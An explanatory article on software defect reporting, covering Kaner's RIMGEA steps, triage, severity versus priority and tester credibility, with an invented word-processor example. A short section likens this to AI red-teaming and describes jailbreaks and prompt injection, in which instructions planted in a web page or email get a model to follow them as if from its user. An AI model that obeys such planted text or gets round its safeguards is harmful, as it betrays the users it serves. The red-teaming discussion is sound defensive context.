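# Reporting and triaging what testers find: bug advocacy in software testing and findings from AI red-teaming

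## Why finding a problem is only half of a tester's work

Software testers investigate how well a program works and where it fails. They seldom fix the problems they find. They write reports, and someone else, usually a manager with a release date to meet, decides whether a programmer will spend time on each problem. Cem Kaner, a tester, lawyer and professor of software engineering, gave the name "bug advocacy" to investigating and reporting a defect in a way that shows decision-makers why they should fix it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models now have their own testers, called red teams, who attack a model on purpose and, like software testers, report what went wrong to someone else.

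### Testing with and without a script

A scripted test is written before anyone runs it. The script lists what to type, what the program should do and what to compare, and a person or a machine runs it again on every new version. Factories inspect goods in much the same way, which makes sense because the design is settled and the same few faults occur at a known rate. *The Nature of Exploratory Testing* (Kaner, 2006) argues that this approach suits software poorly because every copy of a program is identical, so the tester is examining a design that nobody yet trusts. Someone who writes a script early on knows little about the program, and a tester who follows that script will miss problems it doesn't check for.

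Exploratory testing is Kaner's term for testing without a fixed script, in which the tester designs tests, runs them and learns from them at the same time. *History of Definitions of ET* (Bach, 2015) traces the first known use to Kaner's 1988 book *Testing Computer Software*, parts of which date from 1983. The early definitions were loose ("quick tests", "guerrilla raids"). A fuller one, which Kaner published after two meetings of testers in 2006, emphasizes the tester's personal freedom and responsibility, and describes learning, test design, execution and interpretation as parallel activities that continue throughout the project. By then, Kaner no longer considered exploratory testing a technique. Testers can apply almost any technique with or without a script, and most real work mixes the two. In 2015, James Bach, a tester who worked on several of these definitions, dropped the term from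 his own method because he considered all testing exploratory to some degree.

Kaner, Falk and Nguyen open the second edition of *Testing Computer Software* by testing a program that adds two numbers of one or two digits each. Each number can take 199 values, from −99 to 99, which makes 39,601 possible pairs, and their written series of tests covers eight. Positive numbers add up correctly. Every test with a negative number fails, and the computer locks up and has to be reset. A redesign could make any new series obsolete, so they stop planning and try whatever comes to mind, writing down each thing they do. They learn that the program accepts letters as numbers, treats a third character as if the user had pressed Enter, and reuses the last number without warning if the user types nothing.

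A larger case comes from Telenova, a maker of office telephone systems where Kaner worked in the 1980s. A stockbroker who was trying out the system reported that phones crashed at random, mostly at busy times, and one day the crashes disrupted service for a whole afternoon. The team was baffled because every feature worked on its own and they had tested every line and branch of the code. The fault was in how a phone kept track of calls on hold. Each held call added a record to an area of memory with room for twenty. A phone could hold only ten calls, so nobody in the laboratory could overfill that memory without already knowing about the error that let records pile up. Telenova later built a simulator that fed the system long random chains of calls, and it exposed many more bugs. Kaner calls this a classic example of exploratory testing, though a machine did most of the work.

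### What counts as a bug

Kaner and colleagues prefer an older definition from Glenford Myers, that an error is present when a program does not do what its user reasonably expects. They tell readers not to define a bug as a mismatch between a program and its specification, the document that sets out what the program should do. A mismatch is an error only if the specification exists and is correct, and a program can follow its specification perfectly and still be terrible because the specification is terrible. Some teachers still use something close to the specification-based definition. Lecture notes from the University of Washington also count usability faults as bugs, but class a request to change something that already works to specification as a request for a new feature.

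Testers often quote Gerald Weinberg's idea that quality is value to some person. If that is right, a bug is anything that takes away some of that value, and two people who agree on exactly what a program did can still disagree about whether it has a bug. Rational Software's *Principles of Software Testing for Testers* (2002), a course that draws heavily on Kaner, defines a bug as an aspect of the product that a stakeholder thinks unnecessarily reduces its value. Satisfice, Bach's company, has a similar definition but adds that the opinion has to come from someone who matters, which is closer to how projects work. In a 2009 column for his consultancy, DevelopSense, the tester Michael Bolton concluded that a bug is part of a relationship between a person and a product, so bugs can't simply be counted.

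When a scripted check fails, somebody has already agreed what the right answer was. If the script calls for 5 and the screen shows 6, the programmer can dispute the script but hardly the discrepancy. An exploratory tester's finding has no such agreement behind it. In the adding program, the first test, 2 + 3, gave the correct answer, yet it led to four reports in the book. Nothing on the screen tells the user which program is running, the program gives no instructions, it shows no way to stop, and the sum is out of line with the numbers above it. A programmer could dismiss each of these. The report form therefore requires more than the steps to reproduce the behaviour. Unless it is obvious, the tester also has to explain why the behaviour is a problem.

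Even an obvious failure may not get fixed. Kaner (2004), in *Software Testing as a Social Science*, describes the tester's most common task as finding other people's mistakes, simplifying the way to show them, and presenting them persuasively to someone who will then weigh costs against benefits. He argues that when a product fails in public, the testers probably had found the fault, though people like to ask why they missed it. In his view, even the better software publishers do not try to fix every bug. They are better at analyzing which ones to fix, and they accept responsibility for the failures they leave in, while others push the cost onto customers. The quality of the bug report affects that analysis, and Kaner eventually divided the skill of producing a good one into six steps, abbreviated as RIMGEA.

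### The life of a defect report

When the adding program locks up, the tester opens a report at once, because notes written later tend to leave out a step. She records the program's version, a one-line summary, a severity rating, whether she can reproduce the problem (yes, no or sometimes), and the steps that lead to it from a clear starting state. She puts only one problem in each report, since a programmer who gets two together may fix one and mark both as done.

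The next step is triage, which in software means sorting reports by validity, severity and priority, and assigning each an owner and an outcome. In the system that Kaner and colleagues describe, the project manager does this. She may send a report back with questions, but she usually gives it a priority and passes it to a programmer. Rational Software notes that elsewhere a committee, a change control board or a single developer may do triage.

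Even when a programmer reports a bug as fixed, the tester needs to check. The tester runs the exact case again and then tries variations, because the programmer is often wrong about having fixed it. In the authors' experience of retail software for small computers, a team is doing very well if only 10% of its fixes fail. They were annoyed at 25%, and they cite reports of up to 80% in larger systems. A fix can also be partial, as when the programmer of the adding program agrees to handle negative numbers except those from −10 to −99.

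The manager may instead defer the report, which means she accepts that there is a fault but will not fix it in this release. This is often the right decision, because late in a project any change to the code risks breaking something else, and that risk can easily outweigh the benefit of fixing a small error. The book recommends a meeting every few weeks at which marketing, technical support, the manual writers and the lead tester can object to any deferral. If the meeting upholds a deferral, the report is set aside until work starts on the next release, when all deferred reports reopen. In many companies, technical support, whose staff answer customers' calls, wins more of these appeals than the testers do.

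The manager may also reject a report with the code "as designed", meaning that the program is supposed to behave that way. Sometimes this is an honest difference of opinion. The code is also a convenient way to hide a real fault, because many review meetings look only at deferred reports and because it makes the statistics look better. A proposed remedy is to add a "treat as deferred" field to the form. The tester ticks it without changing the manager's verdict, and the report still goes to the review meeting.

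The last common outcome for a bug report is "irreproducible", meaning that the programmer follows the steps and doesn't see the failure. The report goes back to the tester, who tries again, if necessary on the version in which she first saw the failure. If nobody can reproduce it, the authors advise keeping the report open for a few versions and checking each one before closing it. They insist that testers still report such failures, because a good programmer can often work out the cause from a careful description. Rational Software treats the failure to reproduce as useful information, because it means that the steps leave out some relevant condition.

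Few reports go through this process in a straight line, and lecturers at the University of Michigan warn their students that reports take different paths. A report marked "fixed" goes back to pending if the fault returns, and an irreproducible one becomes active again when somebody notices the missing step.

### Severity and priority

A bug report carries two ratings, severity and priority, which people often confuse. Severity is how much harm a defect can do, while priority is how soon someone should deal with it, given everything else that needs doing. The glossary of the main certification body for testers, as quoted by Gühl (2015) in *Software Testing*, similarly defines severity as a defect's impact on the development or operation of a system and priority as its importance to the business.

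A rare crash that destroys data has high severity but may have low priority. Bolton's *Severity vs. Priority* (DevelopSense, 2013) gives an example from Microsoft Word 2010. If the user asks for page numbers in small Roman numerals and enters the value 32768, Word hangs, and unsaved work may be lost. Almost nobody numbers pages that way beyond a few hundred. A manager with a week left before shipping could reasonably leave the bug in, unless it turned out to be a symptom of a security hole, which Bolton points out is possible. He also wonders whether such rarity makes the bug less severe. On the definitions used here it does not, because the user who encounters the hang loses just as much. The manager considers rarity when setting the priority.

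A misspelt company name on the opening screen, by contrast, damages no data and stops nobody from working. It would rank at the bottom of the University of Washington scale, which runs from crashes and data loss down to cosmetic faults. But every customer sees it within a second of starting the program, and it takes a minute to fix, so any sensible manager would want it corrected before release. Applause, a testing company, recalls a similar mistake from 2018, when the airline Cathay Pacific painted its name on an aircraft without the "f". Kaner and colleagues had seen salespeople discredit sound products by demonstrating small visible errors in them, and they warn that bugs rated "minor" tend to stay unfixed.

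Their answer is to have the reporter set the severity and the project manager set the priority. They use only three severity grades (minor, serious and fatal) because they found it hard to be consistent with more. The priority scale might run from "fix immediately" to "optional". Neither person may change the other's rating, so a report can be marked both fatal and low priority. A bug that harms no customer can even be fixed first. Rational Software gives the example of a bug that blocks further testing, which a team might fix before one that corrupts data.

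### The same position in AI red-teaming

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous amount of existing text. It can answer questions, write software and, when given access to other programs, carry out tasks. It can also produce output its developer does not want, such as working instructions for a weapon. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures that stop a model from causing harm. One is refusal training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Another is a classifier, a smaller model that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Safeguards also include monitoring and limits on who has access.

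Red-teaming is the deliberate probing of an AI system for harmful, insecure or unintended behaviour. Much of it is a search for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they had come from its user. A finding is a failure or dangerous capability that a red team documents and submits for a decision, much as a software tester submits a defect report. Much red-teaming is exploratory in Kaner's sense, since no specification can list in advance everything that a model should and should not write.

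Software testing and AI red-teaming both produce more findings than people can deal with. A reader of DevelopSense who had worked at the software company Borland remembered 85 new bugs a day, with triage taking an average of four hours a day. Rational Software describes companies with several hundred open bugs a few weeks before shipping, where the only real question is which 300 to fix. An AI developer also has to choose which weaknesses to work on and which to release with, and the person who found the jailbreak rarely makes that choice.

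## Kaner's six steps for investigating and writing up a defect

The method grew out of Kaner's book *Testing Computer Software*. In *How Many Lightbulbs to Change a Tester?*, Kaner (2003) recalls that he began writing the book to encourage rebellion against some of the beliefs testers then shared and to support many others. The second edition, written with Falk and Nguyen, came out in 1993 and lists ways to investigate a bug after it appears. Right after that edition, Kaner and Nguyen built a commercial course called Black Box Software Testing (BBST). In black box testing, the tester studies what a program does without looking at how its code works.

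By 2002 the teaching on defect reports was known as "bug advocacy". Kaner circulated slides under that title, and in *Lessons Learned in Software Testing* (2002) he, Bach and Bret Pettichord gave the subject a chapter of 47 short lessons. In April 2002 Kaner also taught it to instructors at Rational Software, as part of a module on analyzing test failures.

The Florida Institute of Technology recruited Kaner in 2000. There, he and Rebecca Fiedler used money from the US National Science Foundation to turn BBST into an online course of recorded lectures and practical work. The Association for Software Testing later offered the course to its members. In *Latest Column*, Barber (2008) describes taking the bug advocacy part, which took him about 40 hours over four weeks. The main project was to improve other people's bug reports about OpenOffice, a free office suite. One exam question asked for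 the six-part approach that Kaner remembers by the mnemonic RIMGEA: replicate, isolate, maximize, generalize, externalize, and say it clearly and dispassionately.

### Selling the fix

Programmers are short of time, so a tester may have to sell them on fixing a bug. AgileConnection's *Cem Kaner's Bug Advocacy Slides* says any sale has two objectives, to motivate the buyer and to overcome the buyer's objections. The tester has to make the programmer want to fix the bug and deal with her reasons for not fixing it. *Lessons Learned in Software Testing* calls the bug report a sales tool, but the same chapter says testers should never exaggerate a bug. Testers disagree about whether they should be selling anything, and even Bach, who is credited on the course with Kaner, has reservations.

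In *Follow-Up Testing in the BBST Bug Advocacy Course*, Kaner says that when a failure is significant and happens in commonplace circumstances, either someone will fix it or there will be a compelling reason not to. The six steps matter most for failures that look minor or rare but may not be.

Barber thought the approach brilliant because it covers the testing someone should do after finding a bug as well as writing the report. Most of the steps are investigation, so the tester has to decide how long to spend on them before filing. Practical Testing's *Investigate With RIMGEN*, a recent guide, advises against reporting a bug as soon as it turns up, while *Lessons Learned* recommends reporting defects promptly. A tester can follow both by writing her notes at once and spending minutes or hours, rather than days, on the steps before she sends the report.

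The example below is invented, including the program, the people and the numbers. A tester is trying out build 310 of a word processor. She pastes a 300-page manuscript into a contract, to see how the program copes with a very large amount of text, and the end of the manuscript doesn't arrive. She files this:

> Summary: Paste is broken!!
>
> Pasted my manuscript and the end is GONE. The font went weird too. How did nobody catch this? Fix today.

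A programmer who reads this will paste a sentence into a blank document, see it arrive safely and close the report.

### Replicate

Replicating a bug means finding out how to make it appear on demand. *Black Box Software Testing Instructor's Manual* (Fiedler, Kaner and Hoffman, 2012) also allows the tester to conclude that she can't do this and to describe whatever makes the failure more likely. Either way, she is preparing for the most common objection, that the bug doesn't appear on the programmer's machine.

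The objection is often fair. Black (2000), a test consultant, observed that developers send back many reports as unreproducible. He attributed some of this to intermittent failures, differences between the testers' and developers' machines, and disputes over what the program ought to do. But he considered many of the reports badly thought out and badly written.

In the example, the tester restarts the program and pastes the manuscript into a new document. Nothing goes wrong. She goes back to the contract, and there the end of the text disappears every time. She writes down everything she did, including steps that probably don't matter:

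> Summary: Paste is broken!!
>
> Build 310, Windows 11. Both files attached.
>
> 1. Start the program and open contract.doc.
> 2. Switch to two-page view.
> 3. Open manuscript.doc (300 pages), select everything and copy it.
> 4. Click at the end of contract.doc and set the font to Arial.
> 5. Paste.
>
> The end is GONE and the font is wrong. 10 times out of 10, on two machines. Never happens in a new document. How did nobody catch this?

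The tester can stop this step once the failure appears each time she follows her own written steps from a fresh start. *Practical Testing* suggests trying a second machine if there is time. Software may soon do some of this work. *New AI tool can automate bug reproduction tests* (Punithan, 2026) describes a University of Waterloo tool that helps automate writing tests that fail while a bug is present and pass once it is gone.

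### Isolate

The report now has five steps and two attachments, and a busy programmer may put it aside because it looks like too much work. Isolating means finding the smallest set of actions that still produces the failure. The tester removes one step at a time, tries again, and leaves that step out of the report if the failure still occurs.

Neither two-page view nor the font makes a difference. She finds that the relevant difference between the contract and a new document is a setting called "match formatting", which is on in the contract and off in new documents. It makes pasted text look like the text around it. The odd font is a different failure, so she moves it to its own report.

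> Summary: Paste loses text when "match formatting" is on
>
> 1. Start the program with a new document and turn on "match formatting".
> 2. Copy all of manuscript.doc (attached, 300 pages) and paste it.
>
> The last paragraph is missing. It appears when the setting is off. How did nobody catch this?

Isolation is complete when removing any remaining step makes the failure go away. The tester doesn't need to find the faulty line of code. *Lessons Learned* advises testers to report the problem clearly and leave the solution to the programmer.

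### Maximize

The failure the tester has seen is a symptom of an error in the code. The same error may have other symptoms, and the first one she saw isn't necessarily the worst. Maximizing means looking for the most serious symptom, which Kaner calls follow-up testing. The tester can use the results to answer the objection that the bug is too minor to bother with.

He sorts them into four groups, using the example of a program that scrolls the display slightly when someone adds two numbers. The tester can vary her own behaviour by changing the numbers, adding or dropping steps, or repeating the addition many times to see whether the display scrolls further. She can vary the program's options and settings, meaning anything that stays the same from one document to the next, such as whether it checks spelling as the user types. She can vary the data that the program loads. She can also vary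 the software and hardware around the program, such as the operating system's language, the video card or the screen resolution.

Kaner admits that the third group is badly worded and that students get it wrong. By loaded data he means files that the program opens by itself and that the tester may not think about, such as a dictionary, help file or template. A document that the tester edits as part of her test belongs with her behaviour. He calls the scheme a "somewhat idiosyncratic" way to organize a large collection of ideas, so it doesn't matter much which group a test belongs to.

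The tester of the word processor tries something from each group. Changing the dictionary or running the program with less memory makes no difference. Then she cuts the text instead of copying it as before. This time the last paragraph vanishes from the document, because the program has already removed the original. She turns on autosave, which saves the document every minute, and the paragraph disappears from the file on disk too.

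> Summary: Cut and paste with "match formatting" on destroys text
>
> 1. Open manuscript.doc (attached, 300 pages) and turn on "match formatting".
> 2. Select everything, cut it and paste it back.
>
> The last paragraph is gone and Undo does not bring it back. With autosave on, the saved file loses it too. How did nobody catch this?

A bug that seemed to be a nuisance now destroys a customer's work, and the severity rating should change to match.

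Maximizing has no natural end, because there is always another variation to try. *Bug Advocacy*, a summary of the course by the testers Parwal and Rajpurohit, gives an example from factory software. A tester found an empty drop-down list, and a developer helped trace it to a "#" in a field name. The tester could then try other special characters or return to that day's planned testing. Parwal and Rajpurohit advise weighing the risks and asking the decision-makers where the time should go. *Replicate and Edit Bugs* (Kaner, 2011), a course assignment, provides a minimum. Its list of questions for judging reports includes whether some follow-up tests were so likely to matter that any competent reporter would have run them. A tester who has run those tests and has a failure nobody would call minor can move on.

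### Generalize

The programmer can still object that nobody pastes 300 pages. Testers use extreme values because they are good at exposing faults, but a failure that appears only at an extreme, a "corner case", is easy to dismiss. Generalizing means finding out how wide a range of circumstances produces the failure. Kaner's first advice is to "uncorner" the corner case by trying less extreme values once the extreme one has failed.

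The tester cuts the manuscript to 30 pages, then three, then two short paragraphs. Each version still loses its last paragraph, so the manuscript's size isn't the cause. Only a document with a single paragraph survives.

The tester next tries the bug on other configurations. She may use the same machines and systems as in the previous step, maximizing, where she might change the video card in the hope of a worse failure. Now she is generalizing, and wants to know how many customers' machines will fail at all. Kaner also suggests checking whether the bug is new to this version, because people tend to take a new bug more seriously than one that has been there for years with few complaints, especially if the new one is a side effect of another fix.

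Kaner would then have the tester search the database of existing reports. This takes some imagination, since other people will have described the failure in other words. Closed reports are worth searching as well as open ones. Fiedler and colleagues mention that OpenOffice reads "1a2" in a number field as 12, which the developers consider a feature and plenty of people have reported as a bug. The last place to look is other programs. Programs that share the faulty code will fail in the same way, and their users may already have discussed how serious the failure is. Practical Testing also suggests checking whether different paths lead to the same failure.

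In the example, these checks add a paragraph to the report:

> This happens with as few as two short paragraphs, but not with one. I get the same result on Windows and Mac, and when I drag the text with the mouse. It does not happen in version 4.1. Reports 2207 and 2251 describe vanished text and may be the same bug; both are marked "irreproducible".

Once ordinary text fails on ordinary machines, further checks add little. If the failure had stopped at 299 pages, the tester should have reported that too, since it would help the programmer find the cause and the manager set the priority. In his list of questions, Kaner also warns against claiming too much, such as telling the reader to insert "any file" after trying only one or two, because the reader will doubt the rest of the report.

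### Externalize

A programmer can accept all this and still think customers won't care. Externalizing a bug means describing its consequences for people outside the development team, including the company's reputation. Practical Testing lists evidence that can help: what competing products do, what the press is likely to criticize, how much the bug will cost in support calls, and how it will affect sales or the legal department.

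Externalizing is the easiest step to do badly, because the tester is writing about things she may not know. Kaner tells students to leave such comments out if they don't know what they are talking about or if the developers are likely to fix the bug anyway, so many reports should have none. He finds them useful when the developers are about to defer a bug as unrealistic and the tester knows why it is realistic.

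In the example the release is close and the manager is deferring anything that needs an unusual setting. The tester therefore looks up who has the setting on, and asks technical support what customers have been calling about. She adds:

> Our letter and contract templates turn on "match formatting". Anyone who moves the closing clauses of a contract will lose the last clause and may not notice. Technical support has taken nine calls about missing text since the trial version went out.

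The reader can check each sentence. A prediction that law firms would sue would have been weaker, because the tester has no special knowledge of what law firms do.

### Say it clearly and dispassionately

After five rewrites, the report still includes the question "How did nobody catch this?" The programmer who reads it may well have written the faulty code. Fiedler and colleagues want a report to be factual or constructively speculative, and to leave out anything likely to irritate people unless it is needed to describe the problem. *Lessons Learned* reminds testers that everyone they criticize will see the report. A student of the course, writing as Zagorski Software Tester (2014), notes that angry reports discredit the person who files them.

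Clarity matters as much as tone. *Lessons Learned* calls the summary line the most important line in the report. Many people will read nothing else, including managers who scan long lists of summaries to set priorities. Kaner asks whether the summary describes the failure in about 50 to 70 characters. Zagorski Software Tester adds that the first two words should catch the reader's attention.

Kaner asks whether the steps make it obvious what state to start from, which files to use and what to type. He also asks whether they are in a numbered list that tells the reader exactly what to do and, where useful, what she will see. The tester should remove opinions and anecdotes, but can keep guesses about the cause if they are credible and useful, and should support them with facts. Practical Testing's *Craft a Useful Bug Report* recommends including a few relevant lines of a log file rather than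 the whole file, and says testers needn't explain that a program should not crash.

The finished report reads:

> Summary: Cut and paste drops the last paragraph when "match formatting" is on
>
> This happens in build 310 on Windows 11 and Mac.
>
> 1. Start the program with a new document.
> 2. Turn on "match formatting" in the Edit menu.
> 3. Type two short paragraphs.
> 4. Select both, cut them and paste them back.
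>
> Only the first paragraph comes back, and Undo does not restore the second. With autosave on, the saved file loses it too. This happened 10 times out of 10.
>
> The bug affects any text of two or more paragraphs, including text dragged with the mouse. With the setting off, nothing is lost. Version 4.1 does not do this. It may be the same bug as 2207 and 2251.
>
> Our letter and contract templates turn this setting on. Technical support has taken nine calls about missing text since the trial version went out.

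The summary is 64 characters long and begins with the harm. The reader no longer needs either attachment. The tester has removed the demand to fix the bug today because that is the manager's decision.

A tester can stop editing a report when a colleague can follow it without guessing. Students on Kaner's course practise this in pairs, showing each other drafts before adding anything to the public OpenOffice database. They have to comment sparingly, because every comment sends an email to many of the developers. Kaner compares a series of low-value comments to an attack that floods a computer with useless requests.

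### Bugs that will not reproduce

Sometimes the tester never gets past the first step. She sees a failure once, repeats everything she remembers doing, and the program works. *Lessons Learned* gives another reason to report such errors, which is that they may be "time bombs". Another of its lessons is "Nonreproducible bugs are reproducible", meaning that an ordinary program will fail again if exactly the same conditions return, and the tester hasn't yet noticed which condition mattered. No one can count on a language model to fail again under the same conditions.

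Timing is a common reason a failure is hard to reproduce. If two parts of a program run at once, the result may depend on which finishes first, and a tester who worked quickly the first time may now be working slowly. She can try the steps at different speeds, or press a key while the program is saving. Memory can also be the cause. A program that doesn't release the memory it uses can run well all morning and crash in the afternoon, so it may help to repeat one operation several hundred times or leave the program running overnight.

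The program may also be carrying over something from earlier, like the records of held calls at Telenova, which the last few steps before a crash would not have revealed. Some failures occur only the first time someone starts a program, because the program then creates a settings file that it finds on every later run. The tester can repeat the entire session on a clean machine. Finally, a different font, driver or system language on the programmer's computer can hide a failure. Comparing the two machines item by item is tedious but often works.

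In the invented example, the two earlier reports of vanished text probably came from people using one of the company's templates. They had no reason to mention a setting they hadn't turned on themselves, and it was off in the new document the programmer tried.

If the search fails, the report should state that the failure did not recur and list the steps the tester followed, the variations she tried and the configurations she used, the more the better. Kaner sets this standard for students who can't reproduce someone else's bug, and it works just as well for one's own. The tester should write "once in 25 attempts, on two machines" rather than "happens sometimes", which is not useful to a programmer.

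Kaner also asks students to consider whether failing to reproduce a bug is informative. If a bug seems to occur only on Macintosh computers, reproducing it on Linux would be new information, but failing to reproduce it there may add nothing. If the original report was about an older version, the student should install that version and try again, since the bug may have since gone away.

How long to keep investigating a defect depends mostly on the harm it causes. A defect that loses a contract may justify a day's work, but a flicker on the screen probably doesn't.

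### What later teachers changed

Many teachers now use the abbreviation RIMGEN, in which the N stands for "neutral tone" and replaces the longer last step. Kaner made or at least accepted this change, because the manual he wrote with Fiedler and Hoffman in 2012 uses it. RIMGEN is easier to remember, but it names only half of the old step. Practical Testing covers the other half by including "easy to read and understand" under neutral tone.

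The testing company Altom has held the BBST trademark since 2019, according to the Finnish IT association TIVIA, and runs the courses with the Association for Software Testing. *Fix The Right Bugs*, a QA Hiccupps post by a tester who took the course, describes a talk in which four Altom employees applied RIMGEN to bugs that a team had left in its backlog because they were hard to reproduce.

Others had made similar lists independently. Black's ten tips of 2000 include reproducing, isolating and generalizing. *Writing Effective Defect Reports*, a presentation by Whitmill, a tester at IBM, offers the mnemonic "Can Pig Ride", for condense, accurate, neutralize, precise, isolate, generalize, re-create, impact, debug and evidence. The overlap suggests that working testers repeatedly faced the same objections. Whitmill's list has no separate word for maximizing, the deliberate search for a worse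 symptom, which may be the most distinctive part of Kaner's version.

Bach and Bolton reorganized the material more thoroughly. They credit RIMGEA to Kaner in their DevelopSense course notes (2017), but combine maximizing and generalizing under one heading, "extrapolation". That is reasonable because a single follow-up test often does both, though a tester who thinks of them together may do only one. They also want the tester to tell a story about how the bug threatens something of value to a person who matters, and to include any obstacles she met while investigating it. Studd's short course for beginners, *Bug Reporting 101*, teaches a checklist called PEOPLE that also includes extrapolation, along with ways to find patterns in bugs that others have given up trying to reproduce.

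## Arguing severity, and whether testers should be advocates

### The triage meeting

Suppose the report on the vanishing paragraph is in the database with two hundred others, and the word processor is due out in three weeks. Larger companies choose which bugs to fix at meetings of what *Lessons Learned in Software Testing* calls the Change Control Board, held perhaps once a week at first and every day near the end of the project. A two-hour meeting that covers forty reports has three minutes for each.

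The project manager usually runs the triage meeting. She is responsible for shipping the right product on time and within budget, and every fix she approves uses some of that time or budget. The lead programmer knows which parts of the code are fragile and how tired his staff are. Marketing wants the features it promised on the date it announced. Technical support will have to take customers' calls after release, and whoever writes the manual wants the screens to stop changing. The lead tester explains the reports, but may be too attached to some of them.

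Managers have good reasons to leave real bugs in. One is that a fix may fail. Even at the 10% failure rate that Kaner and colleagues considered very good, thirty fixes in the last week will include about three failures, not counting any damage to features that used to work. Another is that a bug may affect few people or be easy to avoid. In *RST Recording and Reporting*, Bach and Bolton (2017) tell testers to mention any workaround they know of, even though this weakens the tester's own case, because a reasonable workaround may lower both the severity of the problem and the priority of the fix. They jokingly define a "showstopper" as something that makes more sense to fix than to ship, but the definition fairly describes what the manager has to work out.

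A company can also prepare for a fault it decides to leave in. In the 2002 class that Rational Software transcribed, Kaner described giving technical support a binder of printouts from every printer the testers had tried. If a customer called because her letters looked stretched, support could find the page, confirm that the product worked that way with that printer, and offer a refund. For products with a market of about a million people, he found the binder saved many times what it cost. He also told the class that the project manager is responsible for balancing what different stakeholders want, including the safety of anyone who might come into contact with the software.

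In the invented example, repairing the paste function means changing code that the whole program uses. The programmer asks for two days and the testers need a week to check the result. The lead programmer suggests shipping the templates with "match formatting" turned off and repairing the code in the next release. Turning the setting off takes ten minutes and protects most customers. This is probably the right decision, even though the tester didn't get the fix they wanted.

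### Objections and the evidence that answers them

Much of the discussion in these meetings is predictable, and the best-known objection is "no user would do that". Kaner teaches students that the speaker usually means that no user he can think of and likes would do it on purpose. That leaves out users he hasn't thought of, users he dislikes, and anyone who does it by accident. A tester can respond with a realistic case, such as a lawyer who moves the closing clauses of a contract.

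| Objection | Evidence that may answer it |
|---|---|
| "No user would do that." | An ordinary task that includes these steps, or a customer who has already done it |
| "Hardly anyone will see it." | The share of customers who have the setting, machine or type of file |
| "It isn't worth the money." | The likely cost of support calls and refunds |
| "People expect programs to do that." | What competing products do, and what reviewers have written about them |
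| "Nobody here cares." | A named person or department that the bug will harm, and what they will lose |
| "It's too late to touch that code." | Often nothing, though a workaround or a smaller change may help |

*Lessons Learned* recommends market or support data "when appropriate", and a rough calculation is often enough. Suppose nine of the 3,000 people who tried the trial version of the word processor called about missing text. If 200,000 people buy the finished product and call at the same rate, technical support will take 600 calls. At $25 a call, that comes to $15,000, which the manager can compare with the cost of a few days of a programmer's time. The estimate is crude and probably low, since many people who lose a paragraph will retype it without calling.

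The book also tells testers to draw the affected stakeholder's attention to a controversial bug, which is the most disputed advice in the chapter. *Advocacy vs Observation*, a tester's review of the chapter, quotes a passage saying that a tester who expects the programmers to refuse a fix should consider who else in the company would benefit from it. The head of technical support, for example, can speak about 600 calls with more authority than a tester can.

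### Credibility

With three minutes for each report, people at the meeting can't repeat the tests, so they have to decide how far to trust the tester. Bach and Bolton therefore make "Be Credible!" their first law of reporting. They warn that if a tester lacks credibility, people will assume she is mistaken when she reports something surprising and exaggerating when she reports a risk.

Exaggerating a bug's severity works once or twice. After a tester has rated ten cosmetic faults "fatal", the manager will read "fatal" as "minor", even if the eleventh report is about lost data. *Lessons Learned*, as quoted in *Advocacy vs Observation*, warns that testers who make bugs seem worse than they are will "lose influence". Poor reports do similar damage. The book's chapter on bug advocacy warns that if a tester wastes enough of the programmers' time, they will want to avoid her as well as her work.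 Bach (2020) says in *Unclogging the Bug Pipeline* that credibility can take months to build but doesn't take long to destroy. Researchers have since looked for the effect of a reporter's reputation in large bug databases.

Fighting every deferral also uses up credibility, because the manager can no longer tell which fights matter. *Lessons Learned* advises testers not to insist that every bug be fixed, to appeal deferrals immediately, and to "decide to win" when they decide to fight. Together, this amounts to making few appeals, early and with the evidence ready. In the week of the deferral, the programmer still remembers the code and the manager still has some room in the schedule. *Lessons Learned* also says that testing inertia should never be the reason for deferring a bug. A tester who opposes a fix because she would have to repeat a week of tests is also putting her own interests first.

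Most of Bach and Bolton's suggestions for building credibility are ordinary good conduct, such as admitting mistakes, reading documents carefully and finding things to appreciate in other people's work. They also suggest keeping a journal and becoming the project's historian. This could help in a triage meeting, because the tester can say what happened the last time the team deferred a similar fault.

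### Two ways to misjudge a report

Kaner's BBST course covers the psychology of bug handling, which its outline describes as a process of many decisions dominated by heuristics (rules of thumb) and biases. The tester decides whether what she saw is worth reporting, the programmer decides how hard to try to reproduce it, and the manager decides whether to pay for a fix. All of them are short of time and information.

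In *Detection Theory Applied to Finding and Fixing Defects*, Cindrea uses a theory from psychology to describe such choices. Someone trying to detect an event can correctly report it, miss it, raise a false alarm, or correctly report that nothing happened. In triage, a miss means dismissing a real problem, and a false alarm means spending days on something that doesn't matter. A manager who becomes stricter about accepting reports will have fewer false alarms but more misses, and can reduce both only by getting better evidence.

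How strict the manager should be depends on how much is lost through each kind of error. Let *p* be the chance that a report describes a problem that matters, *C* the loss from investigating one that doesn't, and *M* the loss from dismissing one that does. Investigating is worthwhile if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *M*). If a wasted investigation takes half a day and a missed bug leads to twenty days of repairs and support calls, the threshold is 0.5/20.5, or about 2.4%. The manager should then investigate even a report that she thinks has only a one-in-forty chance of mattering. A clear report lowers *C*, because the programmer can check it quickly. The tester's credibility affects the manager's estimate of *p*.

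People rarely do this arithmetic in a meeting. Cindrea notes that when people are uncertain, their expectations strongly influence whether they report an event. In the example, two earlier reports of vanished text are marked "irreproducible", and a programmer who remembers them will expect the third to be a false alarm. Recent events also distort judgement, because people judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember a case of it, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. After a bad week with printing, printing faults can look urgent for a month. The first severity rating on a report can also bias later readers, who tend to adjust it when they should assess the severity afresh.

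Bach warns testers that believing there are probably no bugs makes them less likely to notice one. He admits to making the opposite error with spiders. He is afraid of them and sometimes mistakes a smudge on the wall for one, but he would rather be too sensitive to spiders than not sensitive enough. He likewise wants companies to listen to anyone who reports trouble in good faith, because a few bad reports do less harm than an atmosphere that discourages a good one. When a reader thought it pointless to file failures that nobody could reproduce, Bach replied that as a developer he would be glad to have them even if only one in ten proved to be a major problem. In terms of the formula, he thinks a miss is at least nine times as bad as a false alarm.

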